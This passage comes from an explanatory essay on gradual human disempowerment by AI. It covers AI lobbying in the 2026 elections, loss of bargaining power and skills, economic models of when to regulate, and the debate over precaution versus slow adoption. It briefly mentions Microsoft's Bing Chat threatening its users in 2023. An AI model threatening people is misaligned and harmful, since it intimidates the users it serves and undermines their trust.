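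Such spending can still influence lawmakers. A candidate in a safe seat may be grateful for a donation, and others may fear becoming a target. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law and was running for Congress. Bores lost the primary, although the winner also campaigned on AI safety. White argues in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) that much of the crypto committees' power in Congress came from lawmakers' fear of them, and that their losses have reduced it.

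AI companies also disagree about policy. Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards and spent about $15 million supporting Bores, so AI money was on both sides of the most expensive contest over AI policy. This division makes it harder for the industry to block every restriction.

The 2026 elections therefore count against the idea that AI companies have already become too powerful to regulate. But voters were reacting mainly to data centres and threats to jobs, which are easier to see than a loss of influence. They also voted while most of them still earned their own living and the state still needed their work.

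### How reformers could lose their means of reform

The spread of leaded petrol did not weaken anyone's vote or ability to strike. Kulveit and colleagues describe how AI could weaken such means of influence as it spreads:

| Means of influence | Why it works now | How AI could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | Employers lose output when staff stop work | AI can do the strikers' work |
| Boycotts | Firms need customers' money | People control a smaller share of spending |
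| Taxpaying | Governments need productive citizens who cooperate | Revenue comes from AI and the profits it makes |
| Protest | Police and soldiers can refuse to suppress it | Automated forces need fewer people, and surveillance helps states to stop protests early |

These losses need not come at a steady rate. If machines do nine-tenths of the work in a port but cannot run without a few technicians, those technicians can close the port by themselves. People in the remaining jobs might have more bargaining power than before, until AI can do their jobs too. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise early in automation and then collapse before AI can do everything. If bargaining power followed the same path, workers would be best able to win reform while their wages were still high, when they had the least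 reason to demand it.

A second loss concerns skills. Reformers who want people to take back a task need people who can still do it. The most direct evidence of how AI affects such skills comes from colonoscopy, a bowel examination in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas. It compares examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after.

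The 19 doctors in the study were all experienced. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 examinations they did without AI. The fall was 6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

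This is a large change for such a short time, but the study did not assign doctors or patients to AI at random. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the patients may have differed between the two periods or the season may have affected the results. It found no other study with direct evidence of doctors losing skills in this way. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone caused the decline. By contrast, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, followed six doctors into independent practice and found better results among those who had trained with AI. Six doctors are too few to settle the matter, but the two results are compatible, since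 AI might teach beginners what to look for and make experienced doctors less attentive.

If the Polish result is right, it shows why late action has worse consequences than early action. A hospital that refused AI at the start would have kept a detection rate of about 28 per cent. One that adopted AI and then removed it would have a rate of about 22 per cent, at least until its doctors recovered their skills. Its managers could truthfully say that removing AI would harm patients, even if adopting it had been a mistake.

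### How expectations can remove the alternative

Skills can also disappear before AI can replace them, which Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. When people expect AI to take over a task, firms have less reason to train staff for it and students have less reason to learn it. The money goes into AI instead. The shortage of trained people then makes AI more necessary, as people had expected.

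A law firm might stop hiring trainees in 2027 because it expects AI to do their work by 2030. It could do this even if nobody there preferred AI to people, as long as they believed others would. If AI is late or unreliable, the firm can start hiring again in 2030, but it will have no lawyers with three years' experience. By 2040 it will be short of the senior lawyers who would have checked the AI's work.

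Anticipatory disinvestment resembles the hedging circle, but it removes a supply instead of adding one. Electricity planners who feared a shortage built too many power stations, and customers found uses for the extra electricity. Employers who fear paying for skills they will not need can train too few people, and then need AI to fill the gap. The size of this effect is unknown, and it might partly correct itself. A shortage of trained lawyers would raise their pay, which would attract students back to law. But training them would take years, and AI would keep improving in the meantime.

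Everyday habits could entrench AI in a similar way, particularly through personal agents, programs that send messages, make purchases and deal with companies for their users. Leading AI systems had at least 700 million weekly users by early 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues.

Weekly use is weak evidence of dependence, since people use many services they could easily do without. But a personal agent becomes more useful as it learns a person's preferences and connects to their bank, calendar and email, so leaving it becomes more inconvenient. Using an agent also affects consumer choice, one of the main ways people influence an economy. Someone who asks an agent to "buy the usual kind of coffee" still pays for the coffee but may no longer choose which company sells it. If millions of people did this, a boycott's success would depend partly on how developers had designed the agents.

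### How a remedy can move the problem

People may try to protect their influence in one part of society by relying on another. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this can move the problem to the other part. Suppose AI replaces most workers, and the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People can then keep buying what they need, which solves much of the economic problem. But they now depend on the government for their income, and the government no longer depends on their taxes. A government that wanted to silence its critics could threaten their incomes, and the critics would have no taxes to withhold.

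The same can happen in culture. If AI floods people with manipulative material, they may ask the state to regulate it. A state with the power to decide what people may see and hear could use that power to protect itself from criticism. Giving voters more control over the state would help, but it would also give more influence over the state to anyone who could manipulate voters.

Alaska gives some idea of how strong this objection is. Since 1982 the state has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. As Pierson's theory predicts, the dividend created defenders, and politicians who propose to reduce it face angry voters. Even so, the governor cut it by about half in 2016, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Residents could still respond at the next election, and most had other income. People who lived entirely on such a payment would be in a weaker position,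 although they would have a stronger reason to defend it.

Burden shifting is therefore a reason to be careful about how a government pays people, not a reason to withhold payment. Giving people shares they own leaves the government with less power over them than giving them a payment it can stop. Neither shares nor payments replace the influence people had because the state needed their work.

### How societies removed leaded petrol and CFCs

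Entrenchment can be reversed. Leaded petrol had been the standard fuel for decades when the United States began to phase it out in the 1970s. To meet government limits on other pollutants, most new cars from the 1975 model year had a catalytic converter, which cleans exhaust gases. Lead ruins these converters, so the new cars needed unleaded petrol and filling stations had to sell it. Old cars could keep using leaded petrol until they wore out. The United States ended its sale for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

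Technologies adjusting to each other had entrenched lead in petrol, and the same process now worked against it. Each new car with a converter added to the demand for unleaded petrol and reduced the market for leaded. Reformers did not have to persuade motorists to drive less or buy a worse car. Independent scientists had also been challenging Kehoe's work since the 1960s, so the industry no longer controlled most of the expertise.

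CFCs were equally common, in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed governments to limit them, and later amendments turned the limits into a ban. Developed countries stopped almost all production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's supply, so governments had few firms to regulate, and some of those firms could profit from selling the substitutes. A fund paid for the change in poorer countries, and trade restrictions on countries outside the treaty gave them a reason to join.

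In both cases people replaced one part of a system, the fuel in cars or the gas in refrigerators, and kept the rest. Nobody has removed the car itself, which is far more entrenched than lead was. This suggests that late action against gradual disempowerment would work best on parts of AI's use that people can change without giving up AI. For example, a law could require planning officers to write down their own decision before seeing the software's, and councils would keep most of the benefit of the software. It would also help that few companies train the most capable models, as it helped that few companies produced CFCs.

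Finding substitutes is a greater obstacle. CFC producers could sell something else to the same customers. The substitute for an AI system that has replaced staff is usually a person, who costs the employer more and earns the AI company nothing. Chemical companies could also build new factories within a few years, but planning officers and doctors take much longer to train and need experienced people to train them. A government could preserve the ability to return to human staff by paying for some people to keep learning and doing the work, even while AI did it more cheaply.

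## When is it better to act now than to wait?

Whether a government should act early against gradual disempowerment or wait depends on a few quantities, such as how likely the threat is and how likely late action is to fail. Economists have studied such decisions since the 1970s, mostly in cases involving land and pollution. Their methods show how much the answer changes with each quantity, but not what the quantities are.

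### What it is worth to keep a choice open

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out the value of keeping a choice open until more is known, called option value or, by many economists, quasi-option value. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. If the planners waited, they could still build the road later, but once they cleared an old forest they could not restore it.

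This example, with invented numbers, shows how option value works. Suppose the road brings a benefit of 2 in its first ten years. After that, it is equally likely to bring another 10 or do a net harm of 8, depending on how much people turn out to care about the forest. A planner who worked with averages would expect a later value of 1. Building now would therefore seem better, with an expected total of 3, compared with 1 from building in ten years.

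But a planner who waits will know which case is true and build only if the road is worth having, so waiting is worth half of 10, or 5. The option value is 4, the difference between that and what waiting seemed to be worth.

Option value can also be too small to justify waiting. If the road brought a benefit of 5 in its first ten years, building now would be worth 6 and waiting would still be worth 5. Arrow and Fisher warned that people who replace uncertain quantities with averages always undervalue waiting, but Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stress that this was never an objection to irreversible actions as such. People may also take the value of waiting into account better than the warning suggests. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, found strong support in a laboratory experiment for Henry's prediction that people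 who expect more information will commit themselves less.

In the Paris example, waiting means leaving the forest alone. For AI, the equivalent is keeping people in their posts until more is known about what happens without them. A council that keeps its planning officers can still replace them with AI next year, but it cannot quickly get them back once it has dismissed them. Yet people who talk of waiting to act against gradual disempowerment usually mean letting the replacement continue. Option value counts against that kind of waiting, unless the action being delayed is itself hard to undo.

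### Two irreversibilities that pull in opposite directions

Policies can be hard to undo too. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) gives the example of a rule that makes power companies install equipment to clean their exhaust gases. If the pollution turns out to be harmless, the companies can't get their money back. This sunk cost is a reason to wait, while permanent damage to a lake or forest is a reason to act now. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis ignores both, so it can recommend a policy too early or too late.

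Pindyck (2001) gives a numerical example of this conflict in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*. A policy costs $2 billion, none of it recoverable, and ends all emissions of a pollutant that decays by 2 per cent a year. Each ton in the environment does $20 of harm a year. In ten years that figure will change to either $10 or $30, with equal probability, and stay there.

An ordinary analysis finds that the policy prevents $2.5 billion of harm for $2 billion, so the government should adopt it. But the government could also wait ten years and adopt the policy only if the harm turns out to be high. This saves an expected $1.330 billion, because the government pays later and only half of the time. The extra pollution costs $1.243 billion. Waiting is therefore better, by $87 million. Small changes to the example can reverse this result:

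| Version of Pindyck's example | What waiting saves | Harm that waiting adds | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $1.330 billion | $1.243 billion | Wait |
| The pollutant decays by 1% a year, so damage is harder to reverse | $1.330 billion | $1.492 billion | Act now |
| The government can recover 90% of the policy's cost after ten years | $0.726 billion | $0.824 billion | Act now |
| The future harm is $0 or $40 a ton, so uncertainty is greater | $1.330 billion | $0.824 billion | Wait |

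In the last row, the case for waiting is stronger even though the worst outcome is worse. A government that waits and learns the harm is high adopts the policy then, at the original price. Greater uncertainty therefore changes only how much it would regret having paid for the policy if the harm turned out to be low. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle".

The principle depends on late action being as cheap and reliable as early action, and under the power problem it is not. In Pindyck's original example, acting now would be better if there were more than about a 15 per cent chance that the government could not pass the policy after ten years. With the wider range of harm, that chance would have to be above about 50 per cent.

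Policies also differ in how much of their cost is sunk, and Pindyck concedes that treating all of it as sunk may be extreme. If a council requires planning officers to write down their own decision before seeing the software's, the rule takes some of their time, but only until the council repeals it. A tax that drove a data centre abroad would be harder to undo, since the data centre might not come back if the tax were repealed.

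### A worked example with invented numbers

A simpler example, with invented numbers, includes the chance that late action fails. Acting now costs 10, acting late costs 60, and an unaddressed loss of influence costs 200. The probability that the threat is real is p, and the probability that entrenchment blocks late action is e.

Suppose that a government which waits is certain to find out whether the threat is real. If it isn't, waiting costs nothing. If it is, the government pays 60 when it can still act and suffers a loss of 200 when it can't. The expected cost of waiting is:

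p × [60(1 − e) + 200e]

Acting now costs 10 whether or not the threat is real, so it is the cheaper choice when:

p > 10 ÷ [60(1 − e) + 200e]

| Chance that late action is blocked (e) | Acting now is cheaper if the threat is more likely than |
|---|---|
| 0 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 7.7% |
| 0.9 | 5.4% |

A government that was sure it could act later should therefore act now only if the threat had at least a one-in-six chance of being real. If late action would probably fail, a one-in-18 chance would be enough to justify acting now. At either threshold, the government would most likely turn out not to have needed the protection, like most people who insure their houses.

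Real warnings are less reliable. Let s be the probability that a warning system catches a real threat, and f the probability that it gives a false alarm when there is none. If the government responds to every alarm when it can, waiting costs:

p × [s(60(1 − e) + 200e) + 200(1 − s)] + (1 − p) × f × (1 − e) × 60

Suppose a threat has a 10 per cent chance of being real, and late action has a 50 per cent chance of being blocked. The warning system catches 70 per cent of real threats and gives a false alarm 10 per cent of the time when the threat is not real. A real threat has an expected cost of 130 if the system catches it, because the government can still act in half of those cases, and a cost of 200 if the system misses it. The average is 151, which adds 15.1 to the expected cost of waiting after allowing for the 10 per cent chance that the threat is real. Responses to false alarms add another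 2.7, bringing the total to 17.8, compared with 13 for waiting with perfect warning and 10 for acting now.

If the threat is less than about 6 per cent likely, so many of this system's alarms are false that a government would lose more on average by responding to them than by ignoring them. Ignoring them gives an expected loss of 200p, which exceeds the loss of 10 from acting now once p is above 5 per cent. With this warning system, then, acting now is better whenever the threat is more than 5 per cent likely, even if late action is certain to be possible. With perfect warning, the government could have waited at any probability up to 17 per cent.

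Better warnings help only to the extent that the government can respond to them. Each additional real threat that the system catches saves 140, the difference between losing 200 and paying 60, if late action is still possible. Raising s therefore saves 140p(1 − e) per unit of s. With p at 10 per cent, raising the share of real threats caught from 70 to 90 per cent would save 2.8 if late action were certain to be possible, 1.4 if the chance were even, and 0.28 if it were one in ten. A government that paid for better indicators but let its planning officers leave would lose much of the benefit.

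So far the example has assumed that early action works, which the information problem gives reason to doubt. Let w be the probability that an early measure is misaimed and does nothing about the threat. If there is no second chance, acting now costs:

10 + 200pw

With p at 10 per cent, acting now costs 10 + 20w. Waiting costs 17.8, so it is better once w exceeds 0.39. When w is 0.5, acting now costs 20, the same as never acting. A government that knew so little about which measure would help should spend its money on finding out which one would.

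A second chance after a misaimed measure strengthens the case for acting now only slightly, because it consists of late action, which is expensive and fails half of the time. If the misaimed measure leaves the government in the same position as if it had waited, acting now costs 10 + 17.8w, and waiting is better only if w exceeds 0.44.

### Does society learn by waiting or by using AI?

These calculations assume that information arrives if people wait. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish two ways it might arrive. In independent learning, people find out about a project without carrying it out. For example, biologists can study whether a forest's plants have medical uses while the forest still stands. This favours postponing an irreversible project. In dependent learning, only the project itself provides the information, as when an oil company has to drill to find out how much oil there is. This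 favours doing at least some of the project. Similarly, Charlier argues in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* that the usual case for holding back genetically modified organisms can disappear if only an irreversible release provides information.

Two economic models of AI lead to different conclusions largely because they differ on this point. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) assumes independent learning. In its model, an economy has many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one whose output grows faster. The new technology may also turn out to have many harmful uses (a "disaster"), in which case some of the sectors using it cannot switch back.

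A sector should adopt the technology when the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from a disaster. That loss depends on how likely the disaster seems, how soon it would come, how likely the sector is to be stuck with the technology, and how much harm would follow. As years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that there won't be one. Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20 per cent chance that a disaster will ever happen and assume that one would take 20 years on average to arrive. The chance that one is still to come falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster, and to about 3 per cent after 40.

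Adoption should therefore start slowly and speed up later. In the main illustration, a disaster does damage worth one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back. If the old technology grows by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6 per cent, full adoption should take about 40 years. Under the paper's formula, about 3 per cent of sectors should be using the technology after 20 years, 29 per cent after 30, and 78 per cent after 40.

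If the new technology grows by 3.8 per cent instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth surprisingly calls for slower adoption because, in the model, a more capable technology also does more damage when people misuse it. Fast growth also makes the distant future so valuable that a few years' delay matters little by comparison. The result applies only when the damage is large. If the damage is smaller than what the technology produces, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

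Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that people learn about a technology's harms by using it, rather than independently of its use. The more widely people use a harmful technology, the more likely they are to discover its harm in the first of the model's two periods. The chance is 50 per cent if half of the economy adopts it, and people learn nothing if nobody does.

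Suppose the technology brings a benefit of 1 in each period but, if it is harmful, also does damage of 4. These numbers are invented, and the example ignores that people may value later benefits less. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the technology is harmful, the first period has an expected loss of 0.2. But full adoption reveals whether it is harmful. If it is, people stop using it and lose nothing more. There is a 70 per cent chance that it is safe and brings another 1 in the second period, which is an expected gain of 0.7. The expected total is a gain of 0.5, so people should adopt the technology even though they expect to lose at first.

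The answer changes if people cannot stop using the technology, because they would suffer the damage in both periods. Full adoption would then have an expected loss of 0.4. Partial adoption reduces the loss but also makes people less likely to discover the harm. The table gives the best share of the economy to adopt the technology in the first period.

| Chance that the technology is harmful | If people can learn nothing | If they learn from use and can stop | If they learn from use and cannot stop |
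|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | All | All | 67% |
| 27% | None | All | 45% |
| 30% | None | All | None |

The two models therefore differ less than their conclusions suggest. When adoption is irreversible and the technology looks good on balance, both imply that people should hold back from full adoption. They differ most when people can stop using a harmful technology but can only discover the harm by using it. In that case, Gans finds that learning is a reason to adopt faster.

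Acemoglu and Lensman defend their assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses of a technology before it is widespread. Gans replies that some effects of AI appear only in real use, because they depend on how people respond. He gives the example of schools, where generative AI may first demotivate students by making assessment harder but later give them new ways to learn. Outside the model, Gans is more cautious than the case for full adoption might suggest. In his June 2024 article *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, he accepts that AI's unintended consequences are likely to be hard to reverse and recommends small experiments to find harms while people can still limit them.

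### Which kind of learning applies to gradual disempowerment?

How much use is needed to learn about a technology matters as much as whether any is needed. Fisher and Hanemann observed that if a small amount of development provides most of the information, then learning that depends on development justifies only that small amount. Gans's model does not allow for this, because in it the chance of discovering harm rises in proportion to use.

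Gradual disempowerment probably involves both situations. A trial in a few planning offices could show whether officers stop noticing the software's mistakes. But people couldn't learn whether a government still listens to citizens it no longer needs until adoption was already hard to reverse. The second case belongs in the table's last column, where people should adopt less than they would if they could stop.

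*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) suggests a procedure for the easier situation. A regulator decides whether developers may release an AI system immediately or must test it first. After the test, the regulator decides whether they may release the system or must withdraw it. This suits a product whose harm shows up in testing, but it would miss harm that builds up from thousands of products that each passed their test.

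In both main models, the absence of visible harm also counts as evidence of safety. This is reasonable for a disaster that everyone would notice, but not for relative disempowerment, which people may miss. Suppose a technology has a 20 per cent chance of being harmful. If any harm would certainly have been visible within ten years, ten years without visible harm reduce that chance to zero. If harm had only a 50 per cent chance of being visible by then, the chance that the technology is harmful is still 11 per cent. If harm had a 10 per cent chance of being visible, the figure is about 18 per cent, so people have learned almost nothing by waiting.

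### Acting now in some places and waiting in others

The best time to act may differ between sectors of the economy. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company, so the sector where society would most want adoption delayed might have the least reason to delay it.

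A tax on the use of the technology can correct this if the government sets it separately for each sector. It should be higher where a sector is more likely to get stuck with the technology, and where more of the damage would fall on society than on the company. Setting these taxes requires detailed knowledge of every sector. A single tax for all sectors is simpler and slows adoption, but it can't change the order in which sectors adopt the technology. Alternatively, the government can let companies use the technology freely where it could do little damage and keep it out of the most dangerous sectors until people are more confident that it is safe. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some version of this policy is better than no regulation.

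The chance that automation in a sector becomes hard to reverse may be a better guide to when to act than the damage it does within that sector. A company that automates its invoices can hire an accountant if it changes its mind, but a state that automates its police loses the officers who could refuse an order, and a later government might be unable to restore that safeguard. A government could have good reason to restrict AI in policing now while waiting to see what happens in accounting.

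### What the calculations leave out

The most serious limitation is that nobody knows p or e. Acemoglu and Lensman got their 20 per cent by taking AI experts' median estimate of existential risk from a survey, about 10 per cent, and doubling it to include lesser harms. They simply assumed the 50 per cent chance that a sector cannot switch back. They acknowledge a "huge amount of uncertainty" about such values and advise caution in interpreting their conclusions. Their 40 and 60 years therefore illustrate how the model works, and a government should not use them as a timetable.

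A threshold is still useful to someone who doesn't know the exact probability of the threat, since they need to judge only whether it is above or below the threshold. In the worked example with perfect warning and e at 0.5, two advisers who put the threat at 20 and 80 per cent should both favour acting now, while two who put it at 3 and 12 per cent should give opposite advice. An argument about p is also incomplete without one about e. Someone who thinks the threat is 10 per cent likely should wait if late action would certainly be possible and the warning perfect, but act now if late action is as likely to fail as to succeed.

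The thresholds also depend on the costs, which are just as uncertain. If acting now cost 30 instead of 10, perhaps because it delayed useful medical applications of AI, the threshold at e = 0.5 would rise from 7.7 to 23 per cent. If the unaddressed loss were 2,000 instead of 200, the threshold would fall to about 1 per cent. An existential catastrophe could justify an even higher figure, and if the figure were high enough, almost any measure would pass the test, however unlikely the threat. The result would then come from the size somebody assigned to the loss, and the test could not help choose between two early measures that are both said to prevent that loss.

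Also, p and e are not independent. The example uses one value of e for every case, but if gradual disempowerment is real, it works partly by weakening the votes, strikes and skills that late action requires. Late action is then most likely to fail in the cases where people need it. Someone who estimated e from the usual difficulty of passing technology laws would set it too low and so wait too often.

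Finally, these models assume that the planner's aims and competence stay the same while it waits. A government that had come to depend on revenue from AI could have perfect information and the legal power to act, and still value its citizens' loss of influence at much less than 200.

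## Who argues for acting early, and who for waiting?

The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI's abilities change quickly, but evidence of its effects on society takes time to collect and assess. If policymakers act before they have that evidence, they may adopt measures that do not work or that do damage, and these measures can become entrenched, like the technologies Collingridge worried about. If they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people exposed to serious harm.

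Bengio and colleagues recommend no particular policy. Most people who take a side accept that both dangers exist. They disagree mainly about facts, such as how fast the harm would spread and whether people would resist it.

### When delay costs more than a premature rule

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that the case for strong intervention can weaken as evidence accumulates. They treat AI and its surroundings as a complex system, one with many interacting parts whose joint behaviour is hard to infer from the parts. A small fault in such a system can spread widely, as when a power cut causes internet failures that cause further power cuts.

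Their main comparison is with a pandemic. Closing a border works best before an infection has spread, which is also when the authorities know least about it. Suppose 100 people are infected and the number doubles every three days. A government that waits 30 days for better data will face about 102,000 infections. If it instead closes the border 30 days too early, it loses 30 days of travel and trade.

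Kolt and colleagues use this difference to defend the precautionary principle, a legal doctrine that supports restricting an activity before anyone has conclusively shown it to be harmful. Critics say that precaution fails a cost-benefit test because it gives up the gains from new technology. Kolt and colleagues reply that where harm multiplies, the losses from delay can be many times larger than the losses from early action, which often just add up, so regulators should be willing to act on incomplete evidence. For example, if testers find signs of a dangerous ability halfway through testing an AI system, the regulator might tighten its safety standards without waiting for the final results.

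This reply works for an extra safety test, but less well for a ban, whose costs can multiply too. If a ban lowered economic growth from 3 to 2 per cent a year, the economy would be about a quarter smaller after 30 years than without it. Kolt and colleagues claim only that precaution passes the test in certain cases. They also want regulators to revise their rules often, and they see advantages in broad standards over detailed ones. That would make early mistakes easier to correct, but it would also give more discretion to officials, whom companies can lobby.

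It is also unclear whether gradual disempowerment multiplies in this way. Kolt and colleagues' examples, such as a faulty trading program or an AI system that mismanages a wastewater plant, are mostly failures that spread from one machine to another. Loss of influence would spread through competition and imitation, which may be slower. Suppose AI makes 2 per cent of a government's decisions today. If the share grows by two percentage points a year, a five-year delay raises it to 12 per cent. If the share doubles every year, the same delay raises it to 64 per cent. Asking for more evidence before acting is therefore reasonable for someone who expects steady growth, but not for someone who expects doubling.

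### Who would collect the evidence?

In 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most capable AI models, and called for an approach based on empirical evidence. Seventeen researchers made a similar argument that year in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, but asked for strong evidence only before "highly committal" policies. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, object that too high a standard of evidence delays the rules that would produce that evidence.

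Casper and colleagues argue that the existing evidence is biased because companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft announced Bing Chat, an assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft corrected the faults but never published a report on the decisions that led to them. Researchers also find it easier to test a model than to measure its effects on society, and many of them depend on the industry. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which a large majority of academic computer scientists had at some point worked for big technology companies or received money from them.

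Companies may also avoid recording what they know. Lawyers advise them to be careful about describing dangers in writing, because an engineer's email about a design fault can later lose them a lawsuit. A company that investigates a danger can therefore do worse in court than one that doesn't.

Casper and colleagues add that industries have often tried to postpone regulation by calling for more research, as in the disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, wrote that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay".

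Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, and a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. Uncertainty about an ingredient can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to require the label sooner. Casper and colleagues list 15 process measures for AI, including registers of the most capable models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By February 2025, the European Union had adopted 14 of them at least in part. Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States had each adopted only one, a government institute to study AI.

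The historical part of this argument is weaker than the rest because Casper and colleagues chose disputes in which the danger turned out to be real. These cases show that companies can demand evidence to gain time, but they don't show how often early alarms are correct. Casper and colleagues also warn against treating everyone who asks for evidence as part of one camp.

The two groups also agree more than their papers' titles suggest, because a duty to report incidents does not commit a government to much. Someone who wants strong evidence before a ban can support such a duty now. The two groups still disagree about whether enough evidence would appear if the law did not require it, and the legal advice to companies suggests that it would not.

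For gradual disempowerment, however, the 15 measures mostly apply to the wrong organisations, because they place duties on AI developers, while people lose influence in the organisations that use AI. A register of models would not show that a council had abolished its planning officers' posts. A more relevant measure would require public bodies and large employers to report which decisions they have handed to AI and how often a person overrules it.

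### The objection to control in advance

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, objected in 2018 that people who cite the Collingridge dilemma tend to assume the solution is to control technologies before they spread, but rarely explain what the controls would be. When they do, as in proposals for a federal robotics commission, he thinks regulators would restrict technologies because of harms that are still hypothetical. He expects societies to adapt to new technologies through many partial adjustments, as they have before.

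His complaint about vagueness is fair, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who worries far more about AI, makes a similar one. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz strongly agrees with Kulveit and colleagues about the danger but finds many of their proposals for strengthening human influence too vague. He also asks what anyone would do if the proposed measurements revealed a problem.

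Thierer's confidence in adaptation is harder to share when the risk is gradual disempowerment. He accepts that technology can strengthen governments as well as citizens, and that modern transport and communications helped governments grow in the 20th century. If AI did the same, governments would gain by not adapting, so Thierer's argument depends on whether citizens could still make them adapt.

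### Slow adoption and resilience

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most detailed case for restraint. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but over decades. They distinguish the invention of AI methods, the development of products that use them, and the adoption of those products. Methods can improve suddenly, but adoption is limited by how fast people and organisations can change.

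Electricity is their main precedent. It did little to raise productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. Factories gained much from it only after their owners redesigned them around production lines, which also required new ways of hiring and training workers.

Safety concerns slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether they will commit a crime or make an insurance claim. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Newer methods can fail in ways that are hard to foresee. The health software company Epic sold a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly relied on doctors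 having noticed the sepsis first.

If adoption is this slow, governments can respond to harms as they appear. In the meantime, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend building resilience, which means improving society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They want governments to protect the free press and fair labour markets, employ more technical experts, build early warning systems and require companies to be more open. They oppose "nonproliferation", meaning limits on who may build or obtain powerful AI, because they think it would concentrate power in a few companies and leave society badly prepared if the limits failed.

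They also reject calculations based on the probability of an AI catastrophe, because there is no record of similar events and no reliable model for estimating that probability. They argue that governments should prefer measures that help, or at least do no harm, whichever view of AI is correct. This is sensible where such measures exist, but most measures cost money, and a government deciding how much to spend must still judge how likely the danger is.

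Events since 2025 partly fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account. They noted that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The share of work tasks in Todd's comparison was still small at the end of 2025. But they also predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events, and the forecasting results Alexander reports have put that prediction in doubt.

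Narayanan and Kapoor keep their argument about adoption separate from claims about what AI can do, so better forecasting by AI does not refute it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* applies the same reasoning to the disappointment over OpenAI's GPT-5, which seemed to support their view. It suggests that readers who moved towards the view for that reason may not have understood it, since a single product is poor evidence about the future of AI.

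A reply called *AI is not normal technology* disputes the inference that if AI's effects are slow, they will also be familiar. Gradual disempowerment could be slow and still have no precedent. Electric motors changed what factory workers did, but factory owners still needed workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect something similar with AI, with more and more jobs consisting of specifying what AI should do and overseeing it. They think companies will want this oversight because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable.

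Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence is from driverless cars. Waymo, which had a strong reputation for safety, became the market leader, while Cruise and Uber's driverless unit, which were less careful, failed. But Waymo succeeded by removing the driver safely, which suggests that markets can reward reliable AI, not that they reward keeping people involved. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that if a person must approve every AI decision, either that person tends to approve them without proper checks or the company loses to a less careful rival. They hope that audits and automatic monitoring will preserve human control at a lower cost.

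They also explain why regulation worked better for transport than for social media. When a car crashes, people can usually tell whether the car was at fault, and its maker's reputation suffers at once. The harms of social media are much harder to trace to a product, and regulators were slow to act. The harms of a gradual loss of influence would be similarly hard to trace. Slow adoption would give governments more time, but they might not know what to do with it.

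### What Narayanan and Kapoor say now

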